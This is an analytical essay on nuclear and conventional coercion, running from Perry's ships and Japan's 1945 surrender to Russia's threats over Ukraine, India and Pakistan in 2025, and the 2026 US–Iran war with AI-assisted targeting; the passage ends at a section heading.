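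The close match between the conditions and the outcomes looks more impressive. The chance of picking exactly the five threats that worked, out of 13, would be 1 in 1,287. But Bowen told the Texas National Security Review that the cases had helped to refine what counts as an effective limited option. Because the definition comes partly from these cases, it will fit them better than new ones. A stricter test would be to have researchers who do not know the theory code the conditions, or to apply the finished definition to later crises.

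The outcome of a crisis can be as hard to code as its conditions. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene and demanded that the United States make Israel respect a ceasefire. Kroenig counts the crisis as an American victory because Soviet forces stayed out and the United States persuaded Israel to implement the ceasefire, but Israel's compliance also met the Soviet demand.

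Preble and Ruiz argue that each crisis depended on particular people and accidents, so researchers cannot treat crises as repeated trials and derive general laws from them. This is a good reason to distrust the 38%, but the cases are still useful. One well-documented case can refute a claim that something never happens, and Kargil comes close to refuting the claim that conventional defeats cannot make a nuclear power back down. Evidence from within a single crisis, such as the timing of Khrushchev's offers, can also count against an explanation.

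In both of the successes that Bowen examines in detail, the target gave up something it had taken or installed within the past year, and its own territory and government were never at stake. These cases are therefore weak evidence about what a nuclear-armed state would do if a rival demanded something it had held for decades, and even weaker evidence about how it would respond to a demand to disarm.

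The theory also doesn't specify where the limits lie. Bowen acknowledges that planners would need detailed knowledge of the opponent to judge which limits keep the nuclear risk tolerable. The theory treats cyber and space weapons only as support for conventional operations, which Bowen thinks is not quite right. A challenger with a new kind of weapon would have little experience from which to judge which uses a rival would tolerate.

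### Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine

A government has to decide whether a statement is a real nuclear threat before it can respond sensibly. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich argues in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that only one of them was serious.

Perkovich assesses statements and physical moves separately. A statement is more alarming if it comes from the leader who can order a launch, makes a clear demand, follows losses that could justify nuclear use under the country's doctrine, and concerns a danger that requires immediate action. Physical moves are more alarming if they are secret, hard to detect and rare, involve nuclear weapons themselves, and look more like preparations for an attack than efforts to protect the weapons. Secrecy matters because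 a government that plans to attack has reason to hide its moves, while one that only wants to frighten people needs them to notice.

By these standards, Russia's nuclear alert of 27 February 2022 was a frightening gesture but not an urgent threat. The situation was different that autumn, when Russian forces were losing ground around Kharkiv and Kherson. On 21 September, Vladimir Putin declared that Russia would use all available weapons to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." Drawing partly on intercepted military communications, American intelligence told President Biden there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt.

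That figure applied only if such a collapse occurred. If the chance of a collapse was 20%, for example, the overall chance of nuclear use was at most 10%, plus any risk without a collapse. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November without using a nuclear weapon, but this does not show that the estimate was wrong, because the wider collapse never came. The public also can't check the part of Perkovich's assessment that deals with physical preparations, because governments have not released details of any, so that part is only illustrative.

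The episode is an example of Powell's trade-off between power and risk. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called it the "nuclear paradox", meaning that the more successful Ukraine was at driving Russian forces out, the more likely Putin was to threaten to use a nuclear weapon or move towards using one. American officials made no nuclear threats in response. They and their allies worked to isolate Russia diplomatically, and in November the G20 leaders declared that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was "inadmissible".

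It is hard to say how much Russia gained from its threats. Some commentators argue that they kept Western governments from giving Ukraine enough help to win. Others worried that governments were not being cautious enough. Perkovich judges only how serious the threats were, because their effects on other governments are much harder to measure.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan fought again from 7 to 10 May 2025, after gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls it a "near-war" and says both sides used weapons they did not have in their previous crisis, in 2019. Pakistan retaliated against Indian strikes and announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. The BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* described the announcement as a calculated reminder of Pakistan's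 nuclear capability, but left open whether it was symbolic or a genuine alert. President Trump said that the United States had stopped a nuclear conflict.

Announcing a meeting would rank low on Perkovich's questions, because it was public and involved no known movement of weapons. He finds that neither country's leaders made a credible nuclear threat at Kargil, in 2025 or in the four crises in between. For 2025 he relies on two companion papers, one on Pakistan's approach by Yusuf and Zeb and one on India's by Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. According to Perkovich, both papers conclude that neither country made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one.

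Yusuf and Zeb explain that India and Pakistan normally keep their nuclear weapons several steps away from being ready to use. They found no public evidence that Pakistan took any of those steps in the crises they studied. They call most of the signalling "noise", much of it meant for Washington. In May 2002, Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles within four days, and Musharraf then said that no sane person could think of nuclear war. The noise probably still helped Pakistan, because it kept the United States worried enough to press India to hold back. A nuclear state may therefore gain from frightening a third country even if its rival is not impressed.

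In 2025 India could strike quickly across the border, which it had lacked the means to do in 2002. But its strikes did not force Pakistan to choose between conceding and fighting a much larger war. Pakistan could hit back at a similar level, and the fighting ended in a ceasefire that the United States helped broker. In Bowen's terms, India's option was limited but not effective, because it caused damage without threatening defeat.

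After the 2025 fighting with Pakistan, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike any terrorist haven that relied on it for protection. Dawn's *Next India-Pakistan conflict may be 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) concluded that the fighting may have lowered the threshold for another confrontation. The Stimson Center expects both countries to buy new weapons and revise their doctrines in response to what went wrong for them, so the limits that held in 2025 may not hold in the next crisis.

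## When one side suddenly gained a superior weapon: Japan in 1945 and the American nuclear monopoly

In the crises over Berlin, Cuba and Kashmir, each side knew roughly what weapons the other had. Sudden leaps in power are rarer, and the closest parallels all involve the United States. Japan gave way to superior American technology twice, in 1854 almost without violence and in 1945 after a devastating war. For the next four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, yet it won few concessions from the Soviet Union.

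### Perry's ships

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, two of them steam-powered. Japan had kept most Westerners out for two centuries and had no steamships. Perry delivered a letter asking for trade, coal and decent treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and said he would return for an answer with a larger force. He came back in February 1854, and the next month the government of the shogun, Japan's military ruler, signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships and promised help to castaways. The treaty did not include an agreement to trade.

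Japanese officials could easily understand Perry's advantage. They could watch his ships move against the wind, and they had learned from Dutch and Chinese reports how British steamships had helped defeat China a decade earlier. Edo also got much of its rice by sea, so a few ships could do great harm. Perry's demand was modest because it left Japan's government and territory alone. He had orders to use force only in self-defence and could not have conquered the country.

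More demands followed, and in 1858 the American consul, Townsend Harris, obtained a trade treaty that limited Japan's control over its own tariffs and put Americans in Japan under American law. Anger at such treaties helped bring down the shogunate ten years later. This pattern resembles the strategy of Powell's patient challenger, who gets more from several small demands than from one large one. But conceding also gave Japan time to acquire the technology it lacked, and by 1855 it was training a modern navy with Dutch help.

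### Japan in August 1945

The American demand in 1945 was far larger. On 26 July the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". The warning did not mention the atomic bomb, and Japan's leaders did not know the United States had one.

Japan had already lost most of its navy, and American bombers had burned many of its cities. Its leaders still hoped that the Soviet Union, which remained neutral, would mediate. Their only other hope was a plan called Ketsu Go, which Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* describes as a bet that American morale was brittle. They thought that if an invasion of the home islands failed or killed enough Americans, Washington might offer much better terms.

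| Date | Events | Response in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | An atomic bomb destroys Hiroshima and kills at least 70,000 people at once. President Truman threatens more attacks | The army refuses to accept that the bomb was atomic until it has investigated |
| 7 August | | The cabinet decides to protest through the Red Cross. Foreign Minister Togo urges his ambassador in Moscow to get an answer on mediation |
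| 8 August | The Soviet Union declares war | The emperor tells Togo that the war should end soon |
| 9 August | Soviet forces invade Manchuria. A second bomb hits Nagasaki | The six top leaders split over terms. At a conference that night, the emperor sides with Togo |
| 10 August | | Japan offers to surrender if the emperor keeps his powers as sovereign |
| 11 August | Washington replies that the emperor will be subject to the Allied occupation commander | The leaders split again |
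| 14 August | Truman considers a third atomic attack | The emperor orders acceptance. Officers opposed to surrender seize the palace that night, but their coup fails |
| 15 August | | The emperor announces the surrender by radio |

On 9 August, Japan's leaders split over whether to attach one condition or four to surrender. Togo's only condition was preserving the throne. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid occupation.

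### The bombs or the Soviet attack?

The Soviet attack came between the two bombs, so historians cannot separate its effect from theirs. Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the invasion mattered more. The six leaders did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, partly because some military men had other commitments, but they met within hours of learning about the invasion. Togo was still asking for Soviet mediation in a telegram of 7 August, which also suggests that the first bomb had not changed Japan's policy. The invasion ended hope of mediation and gave Japan a reason to surrender quickly. On 13 August, Prime Minister Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands.

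Frank puts more weight on the bombs and on conditions inside Japan. In explaining his decision, the emperor repeatedly spoke of air attacks, the situation at home and his loss of faith in Ketsu Go. He explicitly mentioned the Soviet attack only twice, once together with the atomic bombs. Early reports from Manchuria also listed only three Soviet infantry divisions when there were at least fifteen. Hasegawa replies that the size of the invasion hardly mattered, because any Soviet attack would have ended the hope of mediation. His argument helps to explain why the leaders met on 9 August, but not why the emperor chose surrender over fighting on. When the army's deputy chief of staff, Kawabe Torashiro, heard of the invasion, he drew up plans for martial law and for continuing the war.

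Later testimony doesn't settle the argument. The navy's chief of staff, Toyoda Soemu, told American interrogators that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to hasten surrender. Kawabe said the two shocks came so close together that he could not say which was decisive. Suzuki said in December 1945 that the bomb had convinced the leaders that the Americans no longer needed to invade. But Hasegawa points out that Japanese nouns don't distinguish singular from plural. Suzuki may therefore have meant both bombs. If he did, his statement doesn't show that he had made up his mind before the Soviet attack.

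Japan's leaders also had to guess how many bombs the Americans had. Japan's own atomic research had taught its military how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb, and Toyoda reasoned that there could not be many. Frank therefore doubts that a harmless demonstration would have persuaded them. After Nagasaki, Army Minister Anami told the cabinet that the United States might have 100 bombs and that Tokyo might be next, but he still wanted to fight. The figure apparently came from a captured American pilot who knew nothing about the bomb and invented an answer under torture. The Americans expected to have one more bomb ready around 19 August and about three a month after that.

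### A plan that no longer made sense

In *Bombing to Win*, Pape argues that Japan surrendered because its leaders came to believe that they could not hold the home islands. The naval blockade had cut off supplies, the loss of Okinawa had put American aircraft within range of Kyushu, the southernmost main island, and the army's collapse in Manchuria suggested that the forces at home would also do badly. Pape thinks neither the atomic bombs nor the burning of cities was decisive. By August conventional bombing had already done so much damage that atomic bombs could not add much, and he thinks Japan would have surrendered at about the same time without any strategic bombing.

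The defence of Kyushu was becoming stronger. American planners had expected six Japanese divisions there at the start of the invasion, planned for November. By August, intercepted messages had revealed 14, along with thousands of aircraft, many of them for suicide attacks. General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the attackers might have no advantage in numbers, and Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the navy in the Pacific, had already privately withdrawn his support for invading. If Japan's leaders had known about these doubts, they might have had more faith in their plan.

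But Ketsu Go could work only if the Americans invaded. Suppose Japan's leaders counted surrender as a loss of 100 and better terms as a loss of 40. Fighting on adds a loss of 20 whatever happens, and they see a 60% chance that a bloody invasion will win them the better terms. Their expected loss from fighting on is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 + 20 = 84, so they fight. If a new weapon makes an invasion less likely and cuts that chance to 30%, the expected loss rises to 102 and they should surrender. These numbers are invented, but the bomb could have defeated Japan's plan in this way without weakening the army on Kyushu.

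The blockade could have had the same effect. Daily food intake had fallen from about 2,000 calories per person in 1941 to 1,640 in 1945. On 11 August, the American bomber force received orders to concentrate on transport, especially railways. Frank estimates that destroying the rail links would have put about half the population at risk of starvation.

Most of the leaders were willing to accept enormous civilian losses, but they feared that hungry and frightened people would overthrow the imperial system. On 12 August Navy Minister Yonai called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods", because they let the government end the war without admitting to problems at home. Punishing civilians may therefore have worked indirectly, by endangering the imperial system, which the rulers valued more than civilian lives. Sullivan (1995), in *The Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, compares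 Pape's explanation with a rival theory in which leaders surrender once the war itself threatens their highest values, and concludes that successful coercion probably requires the conditions in both theories.

### The emperor's future

Emperor Hirohito valued the survival of the imperial house above all else, but the Allied declaration of July did not mention it. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, had suggested promising that Japan could keep a constitutional monarchy, but Truman left the promise out. Hasegawa thinks that including the promise, and getting Stalin to sign the declaration, might have ended the war sooner. *Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* (2021) also questions whether the bombs were essential.

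The messages that American codebreakers read in July cast doubt on this. Japan's ambassador in Moscow advised Togo that the best terms available were unconditional surrender with the throne preserved, and Togo rejected those terms. Even on 10 August, Japan asked for more than the emperor's survival. Frank reads the offer as giving the emperor a veto over the occupation's reforms.

The United States refused this in its reply and, as Pape stresses, made no commitment to keep the emperor. But its statement that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander implied that Japan would still have an emperor, at least for a time, and the reply left Japan's form of government to the Japanese people. This assurance was weak, but the Soviet attack made an early surrender to the United States safer than waiting. The longer Japan waited, the larger the Soviet share in any occupation was likely to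 be, and Japan's rulers thought communists were more likely than Americans to abolish the throne.

The war could end only if the armed forces obeyed the government's decision to surrender. Japanese commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first said they would not. Frank thinks the Soviet attack mattered most to these commanders, because atomic bombs posed little danger to armies spread across a continent. The emperor's order of 17 August to the armed forces cited the Soviet attack but not the bombs. If an attack had killed the emperor or cut him off from his commanders, there might have been no one who could make them stop fighting.

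### What the monopoly bought

American officials had hoped that the bomb would also influence Moscow. In diary entries collected in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr 2005), Stimson compared the American position in May 1945 to a "royal straight flush" and described the bomb as a possible "master card" in diplomacy. Historians still argue about how much such hopes influenced the decision to use it on Japan. In September, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London to negotiate the peace settlements in Europe. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded almost nothing. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway argued that Stalin became more stubborn after Hiroshima to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

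The American arsenal was also tiny. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reported in 1982 that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It stored them unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The exact numbers were so secret that few American officials knew them, but Stalin had spies in the bomb project and could guess that production was slow. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs could frighten people with weak nerves but could not decide a war.

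American planners came close to agreeing. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40% of industrial capacity, but did not think the attack would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. Moscow could therefore retaliate by occupying America's allies, even though it could not bomb American cities.

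The clearest Soviet retreat of these years was in Iran. Soviet troops had occupied the north of the country during the war and stayed past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946. The United States protested and backed Iran's complaint at the United Nations, and the troops left by May. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had promised the Soviet Union a share in its northern oil, but its parliament rejected the deal after the troops left. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, but he gave up little by withdrawing and expected the oil deal in return.

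In June 1946 Washington made its most ambitious proposal, the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its atomic programme while the Americans still had bombs and had only promised to disarm later. About two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific, which probably made Soviet agreement less likely. Moscow rejected the plan.

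In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman sent about 60 bombers to Britain. They were the type that had attacked Hiroshima, but none could carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not end the blockade until May 1949, after the Western powers had shown that they could supply the city by air. The American nuclear monopoly may help explain why Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, which is why Downes and Glaser class the American nuclear threat over Berlin as deterrence.

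Their list of nuclear threats made to force a change contains no American threat against the Soviet Union before 1962. There is therefore no evidence of what would have happened if Truman had demanded, say, that Soviet troops leave Poland or face atomic attack. The monopoly does show that owning a superior weapon did not bring major concessions by itself. Stalin knew that the United States was rapidly shrinking its army after 1945 and did not want another war.

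### Strikes that never came

As the theory of commitment problems predicts, a state about to lose its lead has a reason to attack while it still can. Some people urged the United States to use its monopoly before the Soviet Union caught up. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it agreed to international control of atomic energy. He hoped Moscow would give in but accepted that it might not. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly favoured attacking as soon as possible.

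The weaknesses that limited the bomb's influence also counted against a preventive attack, which could not reliably destroy Soviet power and would probably have started a war for Europe. American intelligence also overestimated how long the monopoly would last. On 20 September 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, rejected preventive war because Americans would find it repugnant and it might not work. A few months later the air force suspended a general who had publicly talked of destroying Soviet atomic sites.

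The United States considered a much smaller attack on China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy worried that even a few Chinese bombs would threaten American allies in Asia. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied options including air strikes and raids by Taiwanese commandos.

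A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, and that China could eventually rebuild after one. On 15 September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium, so destroying the suspected plutonium reactor would not have stopped the test.

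During the 1969 border crisis, according to Downes and Glaser, Soviet leaders believed that a first strike could destroy China's small nuclear arsenal. Soviet bombers practised on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites that June, but China refused to talk until after more alarming hints in August. The Soviet Union never attacked and settled for border talks, even though its leaders believed they could disarm China.

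### What carries over to AI

Advocates of racing to build superintelligent AI often compare it to the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability were too fast for rivals to keep up and undermined their nuclear deterrents. In 1945 the leap was fast and no rival had a nuclear deterrent, but the United States still could not impose its will on Moscow. It had too few bombs and little wish to use them, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe.

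A shortage of weapons might hold back an AI leader for less time than it held back the United States after 1945. Each atomic bomb took scarce material and weeks of work to build, whereas a developer can run many copies of a finished AI system as soon as it has enough computers. A program that plans attacks or breaks into networks could therefore spread through a military quickly. But an AI system that designs better missiles or submarine detectors still needs factories to build them, so a country with that kind of lead could have few of the new weapons for some time, as the United States did in 1946.

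A target would also find it harder to judge an AI advantage than Perry's ships or the ruins of Hiroshima. Even after Hiroshima, Japan's leaders could not tell whether they faced a handful of bombs or a hundred. A government threatened with an unfamiliar AI capability might similarly misjudge its opponent's strength. An AI project may be harder to keep secret before it succeeds than the Manhattan Project was, which surprised Japan but not Stalin. Katzke and Futerman think that the scale of a superintelligence project would probably reveal it, and that rivals might then attack it.

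Unlike a nuclear-armed state, Japan could not strike American cities in return. Its leaders were deadlocked for much of the eight days between Hiroshima and the decision to surrender, and some officers then seized the imperial palace to try to reverse that decision. In a nuclear-armed country, such officers might have commanded missiles.

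## Strikes and ultimatums in 2026: the war on Iran and AI-assisted targeting

Iran in 2026, like Japan in 1945, had no nuclear weapons and could do little to stop American aircraft from bombing it. The United States also had AI systems that helped choose the targets. Iran's response suggests that a big lead in striking power is not enough by itself to make a government give in. Nine months after the war began, Iran had made some concessions and won some in return, but it still refused to part with the enriched uranium that Washington most wanted.

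### From the first strikes to the April deadline

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the United States and Iran were due to hold another round of nuclear talks. The White House said that President Trump would decide within two weeks whether to join in. He sent bombers against three nuclear sites long before then, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. By the inspectors' last count, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten nuclear bombs if enriched further. It had reportedly kept highly enriched uranium in an underground facility that the bombing did not damage, and it now refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites.

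Early in 2026 the United States assembled its largest force in the Middle East since the invasion of Iraq, while negotiating with Iran again. On 28 February, with those talks still under way, American and Israeli aircraft carried out hundreds of strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20% of the world's oil had flowed. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

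American demands changed from week to week. On 6 March Trump wrote that there would be no deal except "UNCONDITIONAL SURRENDER!" By 25 March Pakistan was delivering a 15-point American proposal, under which Iran would end its nuclear programme, limit its missiles, restrict its support for armed groups and reopen the strait in return for sanctions relief. Iran rejected it and asked for reparations, guarantees against future attacks and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. Trump set and postponed deadlines for reopening the strait before settling on the evening of 7 April. He threatened to destroy Iran's power plants and bridges if it missed that deadline, and wrote that day that "a whole civilization will die tonight."

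About 90 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire instead. Pakistan had asked him for two more weeks and had asked Iran to open the strait for the same period, according to Madhani, Weissert and Boak (2026), in *How Trump went from threatening Iran's annihilation*, and China had quietly helped. Iran accepted, but nobody had settled the terms. Iran published several versions of its ten-point plan, and the Persian and English texts differed. Pakistan said the truce covered Lebanon, but Israel said it did not and bombed Lebanon heavily the same day. Within two days Iran was again stopping ships.

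### The June memorandum and the autumn deadlock

Vice President JD Vance met Iranian leaders in Islamabad on 11 April and left the next day without an agreement. On 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports, so each side was now cutting off the other's trade. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely but kept the blockade.

On 17 June the two presidents signed the Islamabad Memorandum. Iran would, at minimum, dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Iran could immediately sell its oil freely, which the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called a major American concession. Both sides lifted their blockades and gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

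The ceasefire collapsed after three weeks. Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait, the United States bombed Iranian targets, and the fighting had resumed by 8 July. IANS's *Trump vows to control Hormuz Strait* (2026) reported Trump's vow to take control of the strait. He restored the blockade on 14 July. The 60 days ran out on 17 August. From late August, the Treasury led a campaign to cut Iran off from oil revenue and foreign banks.

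In October, Vance wrote to Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, that any talks to prevent American strikes would have to cover the nuclear question, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium remained the obstacle. Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) described the deadlock on 21 November, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Iran refused to send the uranium abroad under any deal.

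In early December the two governments had no plans to meet. Iran wanted the United States to lift its sanctions and blockade first, while American officials said they would not make concessions just to get a meeting (Ravid, 2026, *Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials to coordinate Iran outreach*). Trump had put off any decision on further action until the new year. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*).

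| Stage | What Washington demanded | What Iran conceded | What Washington conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An end to uranium enrichment | A ceasefire, but nothing on enrichment | An end to the bombing |
| March 2026 | Unconditional surrender, then the 15 points | Nothing | An offer of sanctions relief |
| 7–8 April | Reopening of the strait | Two weeks of open passage, which it soon stopped honouring | No strikes on power plants; Iran's plan as a "workable" basis for talks |
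| 17 June | Dilution of the uranium and an open strait | Both, on paper; it then attacked ships in July | Sanctions waivers, free oil sales and an end to the blockade |
| October to early December | Talks that include the nuclear question | Willingness to talk, on conditions; the uranium stays in Iran | Nothing in advance |

### What AI did for the bombing

The American targeting software grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone footage. Google withdrew after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System. The system combines intelligence on a single map, where an officer can click on a dot and pass its coordinates on as a target. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, a writer who has published a book on Maven called it "almost the operating system of war today" and said every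 American combatant command has it.

In this war Maven also ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Washington Post reported in March that the two together had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans still made the final decisions about what to hit. Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open conflict at the time because the company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The day before the war began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he gave them months to do so, and the military kept using Claude.

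American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It is hard to say how much AI contributed to that pace. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) suggests that it can greatly reduce the labour needed. In exercises, about 20 people in an army corps using Maven did targeting work comparable to that of a cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the United States had also spent weeks moving aircraft and ships into place, and its planners could choose many of the first day's targets in advance. Software also speeds up only part of a strike. If finding and checking a target takes ten hours and getting a weapon to it takes five, even software that cuts the first step to a few minutes makes the whole process only about three times as fast.

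On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, by Iran's count. American investigators' early findings suggested that the error came from outdated information about the site. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the target, but a faster process leaves people less time to notice that a record is old.

A fast opening attack can also reduce a challenger's leverage, because only harm that the target can still avoid gives it a reason to concede. Suppose strikes could do 100 worth of damage, and the target expects a 90% chance of that damage if it refuses and a 60% chance if it complies. It will give up anything it values at less than 30. If the first week's bombing does 60 of that damage, only 40 is left to threaten, and the limit falls to 12. Even if the bombing convinces the target that refusing will certainly bring the rest,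 the limit rises only to 16. This would help explain Trump's threats against power plants and bridges, since by late March he needed to threaten something valuable that he had not already hit.

The first strikes also killed the man with the most authority to order a retreat. Japan's armed forces obeyed the surrender in 1945 because the emperor told them to. Ravid reported that Qatar has been passing messages mainly to Iran's civilian leaders and Rezaei, while the United Arab Emirates talks to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that controls the missiles and much of the navy. Vance met officials from both Gulf states on 3 December to make sure both Iranian groups were hearing the same thing. A concession from one group may be worth little if the other does not go along with it.

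### The strait and the data centres

American aircraft could destroy Iranian ships and launchers quickly, but Iran needed only a few mines, drones or missiles to make the strait too dangerous for most shipowners to use. Ben Connable, a retired Marine intelligence officer, told Madhani and colleagues that stopping the missile fire would mean holding about 600 kilometres of Iranian territory with three infantry divisions, or 30,000 to 45,000 troops. He advised planning to stay for 20 years. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect threats to work better when the challenger can easily seize what it wants, which the United States could not do here. Faster targeting did little to change that, because the main difficulty was occupying the coast.

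Iran also attacked data centres. On 1 March its drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Banks and other businesses that rented Amazon's computers lost service. In April the Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate, a huge data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. Data centres suit a weaker state that wants to punish a stronger one, since they are large, expensive and impossible to move, and a cheap drone can put one out of action. The attacks showed that data centres are no longer off limits in war, which also matters for proposals to strike Chinese ones. But nothing suggests that the attacks changed Trump's mind. The price of oil was a far bigger problem for him. The war caused the largest supply disruption in the history of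 the oil market, and his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of it.

Iran's control over oil exports has since weakened. The Gulf's producers exported about 13 million barrels a day in November, some 80% of the pre-war level, and about two-thirds of that went through the strait in convoys under American protection, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. An Iranian naval commander told state media that only five or six ships a day now pass, down from more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day. Both accounts could be true, because four or five of the largest tankers could carry the convoys' share of nearly 9 million barrels a day. In that case, almost no cargo other than oil is getting through.

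Perhaps for that reason, Iran's threats have grown more extreme. On 1 December Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament, demanded an end to the blockade and warned that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, "nobody else can export oil either". Iran could expect to lose its own energy industry if it carried out this compellent threat. The next day the chief of staff, Ali Abdollahi, made a deterrent threat, which is easier to believe. He said that if the United States hit Iran's power plants or refineries, Iran would leave no energy infrastructure standing in the region, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*.

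### Did the threats work?

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in April that military success had "created maximum leverage" and opened the way to diplomacy. The timing supports her claim, because Iran had rejected a temporary truce shortly before it accepted one under the threat of losing its power plants. Two months later it agreed to dilute its uranium, which the 2025 strikes had not achieved. Officials also credit economic pressure. A senior official told Benari (2026), in *US official*, that sanctions and the blockade had crippled Iran's economy, and prices in October were 88.7% higher than a year earlier.

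Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the April ceasefire "a history-changing win for Iran", because it seemed to leave Tehran in control of the Strait of Hormuz. A regional official said the plan also let Iran and Oman charge ships to use the strait, which had always been free. Madhani and colleagues suggested that Trump backed down because he feared an endless war, and noted that he had often made extreme demands and then reduced them, as he did over Greenland in January.

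The critics have the stronger case about April. Within a month, Trump had reduced his demand from unconditional surrender to the reopening of a strait that had been open until he attacked. Full compliance would only have reversed an effect of the war, and Iran did not fully comply. The June memorandum is better evidence for the White House, since diluting the uranium would have been a real loss for Iran. But Iran got oil sales in return, so the terms look more like a trade than a submission, and the stockpile was still in dispute five months later.

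A researcher could correctly code these events as a success or a failure, depending on the definition used. Sechser's rules would count only the threats made before the war began, and would code them as a failure. Under the loosest definition that he and Fuhrmann use, the April ultimatum could be a success. Neither label is much help in judging whether the United States gained more by threatening and bombing than it could have by bargaining in February.

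The contest may not be over. Trump said in November that the United States no longer needed a deal because it had secured Iran's money and the strait (Abdalla, 2026, *Trump says US no longer needs Iran deal*). If exports keep recovering and Iran's currency keeps falling, Washington's bargaining position will improve with time, and Iran might yet give up the uranium. That would be a success for a blockade and sanctions, helped by the threat of more bombing, but it would have taken most of a year against a country without nuclear weapons.

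### An agreement "violated two months later"

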